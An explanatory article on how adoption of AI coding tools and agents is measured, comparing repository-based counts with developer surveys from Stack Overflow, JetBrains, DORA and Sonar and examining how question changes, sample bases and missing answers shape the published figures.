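# How widely developers use AI coding tools, and how that use is measured

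## What is being counted

An AI coding tool is any product that uses a large language model (LLM) to help with software work. An LLM is a model trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Because program code is also text, the same model can draft a letter or write a working program. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that runs the best-known website for storing and sharing code, opened one of the first popular AI coding tools to testers in 2021. Researchers and companies have since tried to measure how widely developers use such tools.

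Studies measure the adoption of AI coding tools in two ways. Some ask developers whether and how often they use AI, and others search publicly available code for signs of it. Adoption means the use of a tool, whatever its effect. A high adoption figure does not show impact, such as whether the tool makes developers faster or the software better.

People still act on these figures. Companies deciding how many licences to buy want to know what their competitors do. Investors read adoption as a sign of demand for the tools and the models behind them. Economists need to know who uses AI before they can look for an effect on output or jobs, and policymakers need the same information to plan for training or employment. GitHub regularly releases statistics on public coding activity around the world, called the Innovation Graph, which it describes as "informing public policy, strengthening research,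 guiding funding decisions". Its *Q1 2025 Innovation Graph update* includes a roundup of research that uses the company's data. GitHub also sells an AI coding tool, so it has a commercial interest in high numbers. Its counts may still be accurate, but this interest is a good reason to check how the company arrived at each one.

### Repositories, commits and dependencies

Most programmers keep their work in a repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project's folder. It holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can view a public repository, but only the owner and chosen collaborators can view a private one. Companies usually keep their internal software private, so outside researchers who study code on GitHub see little of it.

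A commit is one recorded change to a repository. Git, the program that tracks the changes, stores each commit with its author, the time and usually a short message. To change a project that other people maintain, a programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the repository. The project's collaborators discuss it, then accept or reject it. A pull request may contain one commit or dozens.

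Programmers usually rely on packages that others have published, for instance to draw charts or read spreadsheets. Each outside package that a project needs in order to run is called a dependency. A project usually lists its dependencies by name and version in a manifest file, and a lock file typically records the exact version of every package. GitHub reads both files automatically and separates direct dependencies, which the project names itself, from transitive ones, which are included because another package needs them. A count of projects that contain an LLM package can therefore include projects whose developers never chose it.

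A software development kit (SDK) is a library that handles the details of connecting a program to some service or system. An LLM SDK connects a program to a language model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes one for the programming language Python. Anthropic's *Python SDK* gives the installation command as "pip install anthropic". After that, a few lines of code can send a question to Claude and receive the answer. The developer normally adds the name "anthropic" to the manifest, where a counting program can find it. Anthropic's *SDKs, CLI, and libraries* also lists packages for TypeScript, C#, Go, Java, PHP and Ruby, so a count that covers only Python projects misses part of the total.

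### Chatbots, code completion and coding agents

A chatbot answers questions in a conversation. The programmer describes a problem or pastes in an error message, then copies whatever looks useful into the project. Code completion works inside the editor and suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing.

A coding agent takes on a whole task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an LLM that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The software around the model first sends it the task. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the project's tests. The software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the result to the session record and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply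 marks the task as complete. An agent asked to add a feature might search the project for the relevant code, edit it until it compiles, run the tests, fix what fails and commit the result.

These tools also differ in the traces they leave. Robbes and colleagues point out that completion inside an editor leaves no explicit trace, since an accepted suggestion looks like any other typed text. Agents often leave a configuration file, a line in a commit that names the agent as co-author, or a pull request from the agent's own account, though developers can turn some of these off. Public code is therefore much better evidence about agents than about chatbots or completion, while surveys can cover all three.

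Code completion with LLMs came first. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot, which used an OpenAI model named Codex to suggest "whole lines or entire functions" based on the code the programmer was working on. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Coding agents became common products in the first half of 2025. That February, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a limited research preview of Claude Code, an agent that could read and edit files, run tests and commit code from the command line. In April OpenAI released a coding agent also named Codex, so the name refers to the model in sources from 2021 and the agent in sources from 2025.

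By October 2026, GitHub was selling tools to run several agents at once. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Copilot app that runs agents across several repositories in parallel, and Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or mix of models for each step of a coding task. Agents were by then opening 40% of pull requests, but this figure does not measure how much of all code they write. Copilot began as code completion and now includes agents, so a developer who says "I use Copilot" could mean either.

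Individual developers moved from one kind of AI tool to another at their own pace. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026), a doctoral student in computer science, recalls first trying Copilot in March 2023, later moving to chat assistants, and first using Claude Code only in March 2026. Sharma has since run more than 200 agents at the same time. A survey that asked only about "AI tools" would have recorded a "yes" at every stage.

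### Writing software with AI and building on AI

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to write a payroll program for a small firm, and the agent writes every line. The program multiplies hours by wages, deducts tax and prints payslips. It doesn't call a language model, so its manifest lists no LLM SDK. If the developer kept the default settings, the commits probably include a line naming Claude as co-author.

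A second developer, working without AI help, writes a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The program sends each question to a model, so its manifest lists an LLM SDK such as "anthropic" or "openai", but the repository contains no trace of a coding agent.

GitHub's figure of 1.1 million public repositories that use an LLM SDK counts software that calls AI models, though readers can easily mistake it for the number of projects that AI helped to write. Such a count would include a chatbot written without AI help, but not a payroll program that was written with a coding agent and makes no calls to a model. A count of the traces that coding agents leave would include the payroll program but not the chatbot.

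The two activities overlap, since a developer can use an agent to build a chatbot. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined projects started after late August 2025. Among those that used coding agents, labels related to AI agents and AI coding tools were heavily over-represented. Many people were using agents to build more tools for agents. Adding the two counts together would therefore count some projects twice. One count also can't replace the other, because developers can use an agent to build software that contains no AI, such as a payroll program.

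### Units of adoption and kinds of use

Even for a single activity, measured use depends on the unit counted. A hypothetical firm has ten developers and four repositories. In one month, eight of the developers use some AI tool, five of them every day, and one of those five runs a coding agent in a single repository. The agent makes 60 of the firm's 200 commits and opens 20 of its 40 pull requests.

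| Unit | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Firms where anyone uses an AI tool | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Person | Developers who used any AI tool this month | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Person | Developers who used one every day | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Person | Developers who used a coding agent | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Repository | Repositories where an agent has worked | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Commit | Commits that the agent made | 60 of 200 (30%) |
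| Pull request | Pull requests that the agent opened | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Function | Functions that AI wrote | Unknown without an estimate |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as "AI adoption". The last row is about functions, named blocks of code that each do one job. Nobody at the firm recorded which functions came from a chatbot or a completion tool, so a researcher would have to estimate the share from the code itself.

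A count of files can be much higher than the number of projects that contain them. Many projects now keep a file named AGENTS.md, which holds written instructions for coding agents. Sharma's GitHub search on 27 November 2026 returned 1.4 million such files, but only 719,000 were at the top level of a repository, where there can be at most one. Large projects often keep several in subfolders, and OpenAI's main repository once held 88. Counting every file as a separate project would therefore give nearly twice Sharma's number. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide to finding agents in public code, similarly warns that its own counts are of search hits, and that one repository may match a search several times.

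Counting repositories gives a project with one experimental commit the same weight as a project that agents largely wrote. Robbes and colleagues therefore also measure the share of each project's commits in which they can detect an agent. They label a share below 1% "experimental" and a share above 20% "pervasive".

A percentage also depends on its base, the group in the denominator. Robbes and colleagues include only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users. This rule excludes abandoned homework projects, but also means that their percentages do not describe GitHub as a whole.

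Surveys count the people who use AI tools, but "use" is difficult to define. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey, and the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* show how much can change within what looks like one series. In 2025, respondents could say they used AI tools daily, weekly, or monthly or less often. Our World in Data counts all three groups as users, so someone who consults a chatbot every few weeks counts the same as someone who works with an agent all day. Other surveys ask whether a person has ever used AI. That share can hardly fall, because people who tried a tool and gave it up are still counted.

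The answer also depends on the setting the question asks about. From 2023 to 2025 Stack Overflow asked about AI tools "in your development process", and in 2026 about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot at the office only to write emails could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A programmer who uses AI only for a hobby project could do the opposite. In 2026 respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used, and anyone who ticked at least one counts as a user in Our World in Data's chart. The resulting share covers every AI tool on the list, so it does not show how many developers use coding agents.

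### Stocks and flows

A stock is everything that exists on a given date, while a flow is what people add over a period. According to heise online's *GitHub*, a German news report from October 2025, GitHub had two large stocks: more than 180 million users and 630 million projects. The report also gives a flow, the more than 36 million users who had joined in the previous twelve months.

The difference can be very large when a technology is new. In early April 2026, Robbes and colleagues compared 127,670 older projects with 12,794 created since the end of August 2025. By their conservative estimate, 26% of the older projects showed signs of coding agents, against 72% of the new ones. The share across both samples is about 31%, because the older projects outnumber the new ones ten to one. The 72% is the better measure of how developers start projects now, while the pooled figure is the better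 measure of how much existing software agents have worked on. The 72% may be somewhat high even for new projects, because a project had to reach 100 commits and 10 stars within about seven months to enter the sample, and projects that use agents probably reach 100 commits sooner.

Stock measures also include past use, because an instruction file stays in a repository after its owner stops using the agent, unless someone deletes it. For a related reason, Sharma excluded archived repositories to limit the count to projects that can still change.

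Reports usually count commits and pull requests over a period of time, and that count can grow without any new users. Constantin reports that developers pushed code (sent their latest commits) to GitHub 17.9 billion times in 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of that growth may come from people who had never used GitHub, and some from developers who, like Sharma, now run 200 agents instead of typing the code themselves.

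## Stack Overflow's survey, 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow has run its Developer Survey every year since 2011 and has asked about AI tools since 2023. The share of respondents who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 83% in 2026. Stack Overflow changed the question twice in that period, and the number of respondents has more than halved since 2024.

### Who takes part

The survey is opt-in, so its respondents are not a random sample of developers. Stack Overflow recruits most of them through its own channels. In its notes to the results, Stack Overflow (2025) lists the main sources as messages on its site, blog posts, emails to subscribers, banner ads and social media posts, and says that highly engaged users were more likely to notice the invitation. Adverts on Reddit brought in less than 2% of responses. According to the company's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI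 at an All Time Low* (2025), 82% of respondents visited Stack Overflow at least several times a month.

The survey may understate AI use, because developers who take every question to a chatbot have little reason to visit the site and may never see the invitation. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit less for simple questions. The invitation could also attract people with strong views in either direction. *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) called AI the "concern du jour" and asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled, curious or wary" or sharpening their pitchforks. The size of these effects is unknown.

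The number of responses has fallen quickly. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) had 65,437 responses. The total fell 25% to 49,009 in 2025, then another 37% to 30,903 in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), although the 2026 survey stayed open for seven weeks instead of less than four. It also had 103 questions, up from 62 the year before. The response totals exclude those that failed Stack Overflow's qualifying questions, about 20,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025.

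In a random sample, even 30,903 responses would give a 95% margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points for a share near one half (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30,903)). But that formula covers only random sampling error, not the difference between developers who answer Stack Overflow's invitation and those who don't. More responses of the same kind would not reduce that difference.

With a sample like this, it is hard to tell whether a change in the results, including the AI figures, reflects a change in developers or only in the survey. For example, Stack Overflow says on its 2026 results page that more technologists are turning to freelance work, because the share who described their organisation as "just me" rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. But in its announcement, it says that about the same percentage as before called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed. A different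 mix of respondents or a different reading of the question could explain the jump, even if no one moved to freelance work.

### Using AI and planning to use it

In 2023 and 2024, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their development process, and those who did not could say whether they planned to. Its press releases often add those planning to use the tools to those already using them, which gives a higher figure and a much flatter trend than counting current users alone.

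| Year | Use AI tools | Plan to soon | Use or plan to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 26% | 70% |
| 2024 | 62% | 14% | 76% |
| 2025 | 79% | 5% | 84% |
| 2026 | 83% | – | – |

The 2023 row comes from the highlights Stack Overflow (2023) published that June. The later shares of users, up to 2025, come from its retrospective *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The 2026 figure is the share who use at least one AI tool in their work. It comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) by Ardan Labs, a software training and consulting company.

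Actual use rose by 35 points between 2023 and 2025, while the combined figure rose by only 14, because many of the new users had probably already been counted as planning to use the tools. Actual use then rose from 79% in 2025 to 83% in 2026, but someone who compares the 83% with the combined figure of 84% from the 2025 headlines might conclude that adoption has stalled.

The share of respondents who used AI in 2025 was higher than the share who used it or planned to in 2024. Either some people who had no plans to use AI started using it within a year, or the 2025 survey reached a different group of people. Stack Overflow does not follow the same respondents from year to year, so the published totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

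### How the question changed

The 2025 survey replaced "yes" with "daily", "weekly" and "monthly or infrequently". Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) puts these groups at 47.1%, 17.7% and 13.7% of those who answered, which together make the 79%. The new options may have led some occasional users to report their use. Someone who had asked a chatbot for help twice that spring might have answered "no" to the old question but "monthly or infrequently" to the new one.

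Some of the 17-point rise between 2024 and 2025 may come from the new answers, but we can't tell from the survey how much. If everybody in the lowest group would have answered "no" to the old question, the 2025 figure would have been about 65%, only three points above 2024. The true effect is surely smaller, since plenty of people who use a tool once a month would say that they use it. The rise from 44% to 62% from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the question stayed the same.

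In 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question to ask about AI tools or agents in a person's role at work, and respondents now tick the kinds they use from a list. The list may remind people of tools they would otherwise have forgotten, which would raise the figure, while the restriction to work could lower it. The figure rose from 79% to 83%, a small enough change that the list could have produced it or the restriction to work could have hidden a larger rise.

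Our World in Data's chart covers only professional developers, whose definition also changed. Until 2025, these were people who described themselves as developers by profession. The 2026 survey dropped that question, so Our World in Data counts those who said they "create code as a primary part of [their] job". This change might exclude a software manager who now rarely writes code and add a biologist who programs all day. Other surveys define the group differently. When JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, reports daily use among professional developers, it includes architects, data analysts and testers who code.

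The new definition probably matters less than the new question. In 2025, 80.8% of professional developers used AI tools, against 78.5% of all respondents. Because these figures are only about two points apart, changing who counts as a professional developer is unlikely to shift the result much.

Our World in Data combines the years using the individual answers that Stack Overflow publishes. For each year, it calculates the share of professional developers who use any AI tool, however often, leaving out those who skipped the question. This makes the calculation consistent but doesn't correct for differences in the questions people were asked. According to an earlier version of the chart's notes, Our World in Data had between 26,004 and 67,237 respondents a year up to 2025, with the fewest in 2025.

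### Daily use and the pulse surveys

Daily use is a better measure of how far AI has become part of ordinary work than the 79% figure. Stack Overflow first asked about daily use in 2025, when 47.1% of all respondents and 50.6% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. Among professionals, the share was highest for those with one to five years of experience (55.5%) and lowest for those with more than ten (47.3%).

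Stack Overflow also runs short "pulse" surveys between the annual ones. One from February 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, put daily use at 58%. Almost 900 people took part, compared with the 33,662 who answered the 2025 question. The pulse survey was about learning with AI, and Stack Overflow designed it with OpenAI, which sells AI coding tools.

A different mix of ages could not easily have produced this rise, because daily use went up at every level of experience. It rose by 6 to 13 points in each group, reaching 68% among early-career developers, 59% among mid-career developers and 56% among experienced ones. Even a sample of only early-career developers would have shown daily use of about 56% in 2025. The breakdown cannot rule out that the pulse attracted people who were already interested in AI, whatever their age.

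The reported change is much larger for agents. In 2025, 14% of respondents used them at work every day and 31% used them at all. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reported 37% daily use and 59% overall use in a pulse survey from April 2026. Only 1,100 people answered, but chance would move the result by about three points in a random sample of that size, so the small sample alone cannot explain the 23-point rise in daily use.

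A more serious problem is that the invitation gave people who used agents an obvious reason to respond. In *Human input needed* (2026), Stack Overflow asked readers to take part in "a new survey on agent use in the workplace", whereas the 2025 question was part of a general survey about respondents' work and tools.

Yet 21% of respondents to the April pulse said they used neither agents nor any other AI-assisted technology, about the same as the 21.5% who did not use AI tools in the 2025 annual survey. That share should have been lower if the subject had mainly put off people who avoid AI. The pulse may still have drawn too many agent users and too few people who use only chatbots or completion. Even so, it seems likely that daily agent use doubled between mid-2025 and April 2026, since that would require a share of only 28%, though the pulse's exact figure of 37% is less certain.

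The comparison chart that Stack Overflow published with the April results also swaps two labels for 2025. It shows 37% of that year's respondents as using other AI technology but no agents, and 14% as using no AI at all. In the original 2025 results, 13.8% used AI only in "copilot/autocomplete mode", and 37.9% had no plans to use agents but may have used other AI tools. On the chart, the share of people who use no AI appears to rise from 14% to 21% within a year, which the 2025 answers do not support.

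The breakdown by job deserves even more caution. Stack Overflow attributes part of the growth to software architects, 52% of whom used agents daily, and senior executives, 50% of whom did. The percentages for executives could all come from a group of as few as 14 people, and those for architects from as few as 27. If only 14 executives responded, each would account for about seven percentage points. Full-stack developers, who work on both the user interface and the server side of an application, made up most of the sample, and 40% of them used agents daily.

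### The 2026 headlines and their bases

Most of the figures that Stack Overflow highlighted in October 2026 are shares of a subset of respondents. The announcement says that 73% use AI coding assistants or agents daily, but that is a share of people who already use those tools. The 2025 figure of 47.1% is a share of everyone who answered, so part of the apparent 26-point increase comes from excluding non-users.

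The other published figures allow a rough estimate of daily use among all respondents. At most 83% of respondents use coding assistants or agents, since that is the share who use any AI tool. Daily users of coding assistants are therefore at most 0.73 × 0.83, or 61%, of respondents, and the real share is probably lower. Stack Overflow says that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. If the 73% refers to that group, the daily share is 0.73 × 0.66 × 0.83, or about 40% of respondents. Both calculations assume that the three percentages come from roughly the same people. They also leave out anyone who uses a chatbot every day but no coding assistant, so daily use of any AI tool could be higher.

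In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 80% of the people who use AI every day use it for at least an hour a day. The headline on the results page wrongly gives this figure as a share of all respondents. The accompanying chart shows 31% spending four hours or more, 24% between two and four, and 26% between one and two, which adds up to 81%. Stack Overflow's announcement describes the top group as about a third of daily users, and Ardan Labs also gives the hours as shares of daily AI users.

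The other results also make the headline implausible. If 80% of all respondents spent an hour a day with AI and 83% used it at all, only 3% would use it for less than an hour a day. But more than a quarter of people who use coding assistants don't use them every day.

Converting the figure to a share of all respondents means multiplying it by the share who use AI daily. Daily users cannot exceed 83% of respondents, so at most 67% of respondents can use AI for an hour or more a day. With the 58% from the February pulse, the result would be 47%, so a claim about four fifths of developers may apply to only about half of them.

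### Trust

On its 2026 results page, Stack Overflow says that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the company had changed the question. In 2025 it asked how much people trusted the accuracy of the output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with a neutral option. In 2026 it asked under what circumstances they trusted it.

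| 2025 answers | Share | 2026 answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% | For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% | For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Neutral (remainder) | 21.6% | When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% | For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% | Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
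| – | – | Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The rows of the table do not correspond to one another. The 87% is the sum of the four 2026 answers that begin with "I trust it", and by far the most popular of these is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A programmer who distrusts AI and therefore checks every line could choose that answer in 2026 and "somewhat distrust" in 2025 without changing their opinion. Trust rose from 33% in 2025 to 87% in 2026 if all four answers count as trust, but fell to 23% if only the people who trust AI for many tasks are counted.

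The starting figure of 31% is also doubtful, because Stack Overflow reported 33% for 2025. The 2025 press release does include the figure 31%, but for the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024, before distrust rose to 46%. The writer of the 2026 headline may have used the wrong number.

Different groups of people probably also answered the two questions. In 2025 almost as many people answered the trust question as the question on use, so plenty of non-users must have given an opinion. In 2026 only 74 of 14,304 people chose "not sure / I do not use AI tools", although about 17% of respondents use none. Some non-users may have said instead that they don't trust AI for most tasks, but only 13% gave either answer. Many non-users probably skipped the question or never saw it. Leaving them out raises the share who trust AI, because people who use AI more tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow noted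 in its February article that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, against 30% of weekly users.

The survey questions about agents allow a better comparison because they covered the same concerns in both years. According to Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. The April sample has the weaknesses already described, and people who use agents are probably less worried about them. Still, a fall of 10 to 12 points in strong concern is more believable over one year than a near tripling of trust.

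Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in finding that developers use AI heavily but worry about its reliability. It sells its archive of human answers to AI companies as a way to improve "AI performance and trust", and it offers businesses a product that supplies knowledge to their AI systems. This interest is not evidence that anyone altered the data, and the company publishes enough detail for others to find the errors in its headlines.

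### Missing answers

These percentages leave out people who did not answer the question. In 2025 Stack Overflow kept 49,009 responses, but only 33,662 (68.7%) included an answer about AI use. The 47.1% who use AI daily are about 15,855 of those 33,662 people. Nobody knows how the other 15,347 would have answered, but one can calculate the lowest and highest share their answers could have produced.

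If none of the 15,347 people who did not answer used AI daily, the share of the whole sample who did would be 15,855 / 49,009, or 32%. If all of them did, it would be (15,855 + 15,347) / 49,009, or 64%. In general, if a fraction *r* of the sample answers a question and a fraction *p* of those say yes, the share of the whole sample lies between *p* × *r* and *p* × *r* + (1 − *r*). The limits differ by 1 − *r*, the fraction who did not answer, whatever the value of *p*.

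Missing answers were a bigger problem in 2026. Of the 30,903 responses, 14,428 included an answer to the question on attitudes to AI and 14,304 included an answer to the one on trust, less than half in each case.

| Question | Answered | Share of those who answered | Possible share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools, 2025 | 33,662 of 49,009 | 78.5% | 54% to 85% |
| Use AI tools daily, 2025 | 33,662 of 49,009 | 47.1% | 32% to 64% |
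| Use agents daily, 2025 | 31,877 of 49,009 | 14.1% | 9% to 44% |
| View AI favourably, 2026 | 14,428 of 30,903 | 62.0% | 29% to 82% |
| Trust AI in some circumstances, 2026 | 14,304 of 30,903 | 87.2% | 40% to 94% |

The announcement says that 62% of "all respondents" view AI favourably, but based on these numbers, the true share of all respondents could be from 29% to 82%. The range for the 83% figure on using AI at work would be similarly wide if about as many people answered that question.

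The limits are deliberately extreme, and the truth is probably much closer to the published figures. Many people who leave a question blank have given up on a long questionnaire. Other questions had gaps as well as the ones about AI. In 2026, 21,115 people gave the size of their employer, 18,876 rated their job satisfaction and 16,664 said where they look for answers. Some respondents may also never have seen a question because it did not apply to them, so their answers are not really missing.

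A less extreme assumption gives a better sense of the likely error. If daily use was ten points lower among people who skipped the 2025 question than among those who answered, the share for the whole sample would be 44%, not 47.1%. At a response rate similar to that of the 2026 AI questions, the same gap would change the result by about five points. That is more than the rise in AI use from 79% to 83%, so a comparison between the two years depends partly on who continued as far as the AI questions.

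None of these ranges covers the roughly 15,000 responses that Stack Overflow discarded in 2025, or the developers who never saw the invitation.

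## Other developer surveys and why their figures differ

In mid-2025, 47% of Stack Overflow's respondents said they used AI tools every day. Other surveys between mid-2025 and mid-2026 produced figures of 68%, 72% and 90%. The surveys covered different tools, groups of people and frequencies of use, so their figures can differ and still all be correct. But all of the surveys, including Stack Overflow's, rely on people who chose to take part.

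### What each survey asked

JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI coding tools, surveys developers every year and runs shorter polls about AI in between. JetBrains' *Methodology* (2025) reports a sample of 24,534 developers from 194 countries and regions for the annual survey of April to June 2025. The technology journalist Krill (2025) reports that 85% of them regularly used AI tools for coding and development. 62% used an AI coding assistant, agent or code editor, so the rest of the 85% presumably relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Regularly" could mean every day to one respondent and every other week to another. Krill describes the remaining 15% as people who had not adopted AI "in their daily work", which could mislead readers into thinking that the 85% were daily users.

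JetBrains polled more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90% regularly used at least one AI tool at work for coding and development, and 74% used a specialised one.

The next annual survey, from May to July 2026, reached more than 15,000 professional developers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The post specifies "local agents or remote cloud agents", meaning those that run on the developer's own computer or on a provider's servers, so the figures are for agents and not AI tools in general. JetBrains does not give the question's wording, so it is unclear whether respondents saw a definition of an agent.

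Some respondents may have understood "agent" broadly. At work, 39% of developers used Claude Code, 16% used Codex and 7% used OpenCode, all of which are coding agents. Even if nobody used more than one of them, they would cover only 62% of developers. The other 28 points would have to come from people who used only other products, such as Copilot (21%) and Cursor (12%), which also offer code completion and chat. A developer who used Copilot only for completion might still have counted it as an agent.

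The January poll also suggests a broad reading. Agents are one kind of specialised tool, so at most 74% of developers can have used them regularly then. To reach 90% by the summer, at least 16% of all developers would have had to take up their first specialised tool within about half a year. That is possible, since the share using Claude Code more than doubled over the same period, but Stack Overflow's pulse survey in April 2026 found only 37% using agents daily. A few weeks' growth could hardly explain the gap between 37% and 68%.

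JetBrains published its full 2026 report in November. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item generated by an AI model, reports 28,945 responses and says that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. Its shares for Claude Code and Copilot match those JetBrains gave in August. If the 96% and the 90% cover roughly the same group of developers, about 94% of AI users worked with an agent every week (0.90 / 0.96). In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 66% of AI users worked with coding agents at all.

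Google Cloud's DORA research programme studies how teams build and release software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based partly on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA counts 90% of them as using AI in their work. It asked them, "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?" (*Survey Questions*, 2025). Respondents could answer only yes or no, so the 90% includes occasional users.

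The DORA figure also covers more than programming. Respondents could be designers, product managers, or marketing or sales professionals, and the survey's list of possible uses for AI included email and calendar management. Even so, *DORA Report 2025 Summary (State of AI-assisted Software Development)* (2025), an article on Scrum.org, states that "90% of developers now use AI daily". The survey did not ask whether people used AI daily, and not all of the 90% were developers.

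DORA asked respondents to estimate how many hours they had interacted with AI on their most recent workday. This is a good way to measure frequency because people only have to remember one day rather than summarise a habit. If those days were typical, the share of respondents reporting more than zero hours would estimate the share who use AI on a given workday. As of July 2026, the latest report on DORA's website was a guide to calculating the return on AI spending, so there was no newer survey to compare with.

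Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that checks code for bugs and security flaws. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that 72% of developers who have tried AI coding tools use them every day. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, all of whom had used AI in their job within the past year. The survey therefore left out people who had never used AI or had tried it earlier and given up.

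Multiplying Sonar's 72% by the share of developers who use AI at all gives an estimate for all developers. The estimate is 57% with Stack Overflow's 79% for 2025, or 65% with DORA's 90%. This adjustment reduces the 25-point gap between Sonar's figure and Stack Overflow's 47% by 15 or 7 points.

The wording of Sonar's question may explain some of the remaining difference. Sonar asked how often "you / your team or company" use AI coding tools, so a manager who never uses them could truthfully answer "daily" if their team did. Fifteen percent of respondents only managed developers. The sample also leaned towards North America, where 52% of respondents were based, and technology companies, which employed 62%.

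State of Web Dev AI 2026 was an open survey of web developers. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post by a developer who had encouraged readers to take part, puts the number of respondents at 7,258. Respondents said that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% in 2025. This average does not show how many developers use AI. It would be 56% if every developer generated 56% of their code with AI, or if 56% of developers generated all their code with AI and the rest generated none.

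In October 2025, Sonar's respondents said that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code. This falls between the two web development figures, but Sonar's question covered a broader category of code. Sonar's chart also shows 6% for 2023, a figure respondents recalled two years later.

| Survey | Period | Base | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, annual | April–June 2025 | 24,534 developers | Regular use of AI tools for coding | 85% |
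| DORA | June–July 2025 | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals | Any current use of AI at work | 90% |
| Sonar | October 2025 | 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year | Use of AI coding tools by "you / your team or company" | 72% daily |
| JetBrains, poll | January 2026 | Over 10,000 professional developers | Regular use of any AI tool for coding at work | 90% |
| State of Web Dev AI | April 2026 | 7,258 web developers | Share of their code that AI generated | 56% on average |
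| JetBrains, annual | May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers | Use of coding agents at work | 90% weekly, 68% daily |

Three results in the table are 90%, but each means something different. Only Sonar and the 2026 JetBrains survey report a figure for daily use. Sonar's figure excludes non-users and JetBrains's covers agents, so neither can be combined with Stack Overflow's 47% to show change over time.

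### Who runs the surveys

Most of these organisations sell something related to the results. JetBrains has its own coding agent, Junie. Google sells access to its Gemini models. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Kim and Harvey, 2025), a conference talk with the same title as the DORA report, lists GitHub and GitLab among the programme's partners. Sonar benefits if developers use AI heavily and worry about the code it writes, and its report ends with a chapter recommending SonarQube.

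None of this shows that the counts are wrong. JetBrains published figures showing that a competitor's product leads the market and that the share of developers using JetBrains' own AI tools fell from 11% in January to 9% in the summer. A commercial interest is more likely to affect which results become headlines. Sonar announces that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to work correctly, but that group includes everyone who only "somewhat" agreed that they trust it.

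### How quotas and weights work

JetBrains calls its surveys "globally representative". It uses quotas and weights to make each sample resemble the world's developers in certain respects, because no list of all developers exists from which to draw a random sample.

A quota sets how many responses to collect from each group. If 10% of all developers live in India, a survey of 10,000 needs 1,000 responses from India. Weighting corrects imbalances after the responses are collected. The simplest weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so if India supplied only 5% of responses, each Indian respondent would count twice.

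For the 2025 survey, JetBrains describes a longer procedure:

1. It began with people who had come through adverts and referrals, because they were less likely to be its customers than people who follow its own channels. It collected at least 300 such responses in each of 19 regions.
2. It weighted these responses so that each region's share matched its estimated share of the world's professional developers.
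3. It set the share of students and unemployed people to 17% in every country. This was the previous year's figure and the only estimate available.
4. Within each region, it used the weighted responses to calculate what share of developers used each of more than 30 programming languages, what share used JetBrains products and what share had never heard of the company. These shares became targets.
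5. It added the people recruited through its own channels and through adverts aimed at users of particular languages. It then gave every respondent an individual weight so that the whole sample met the targets.
6. It multiplied the share of JetBrains users by 0.9, because they may have been more willing to complete the survey.

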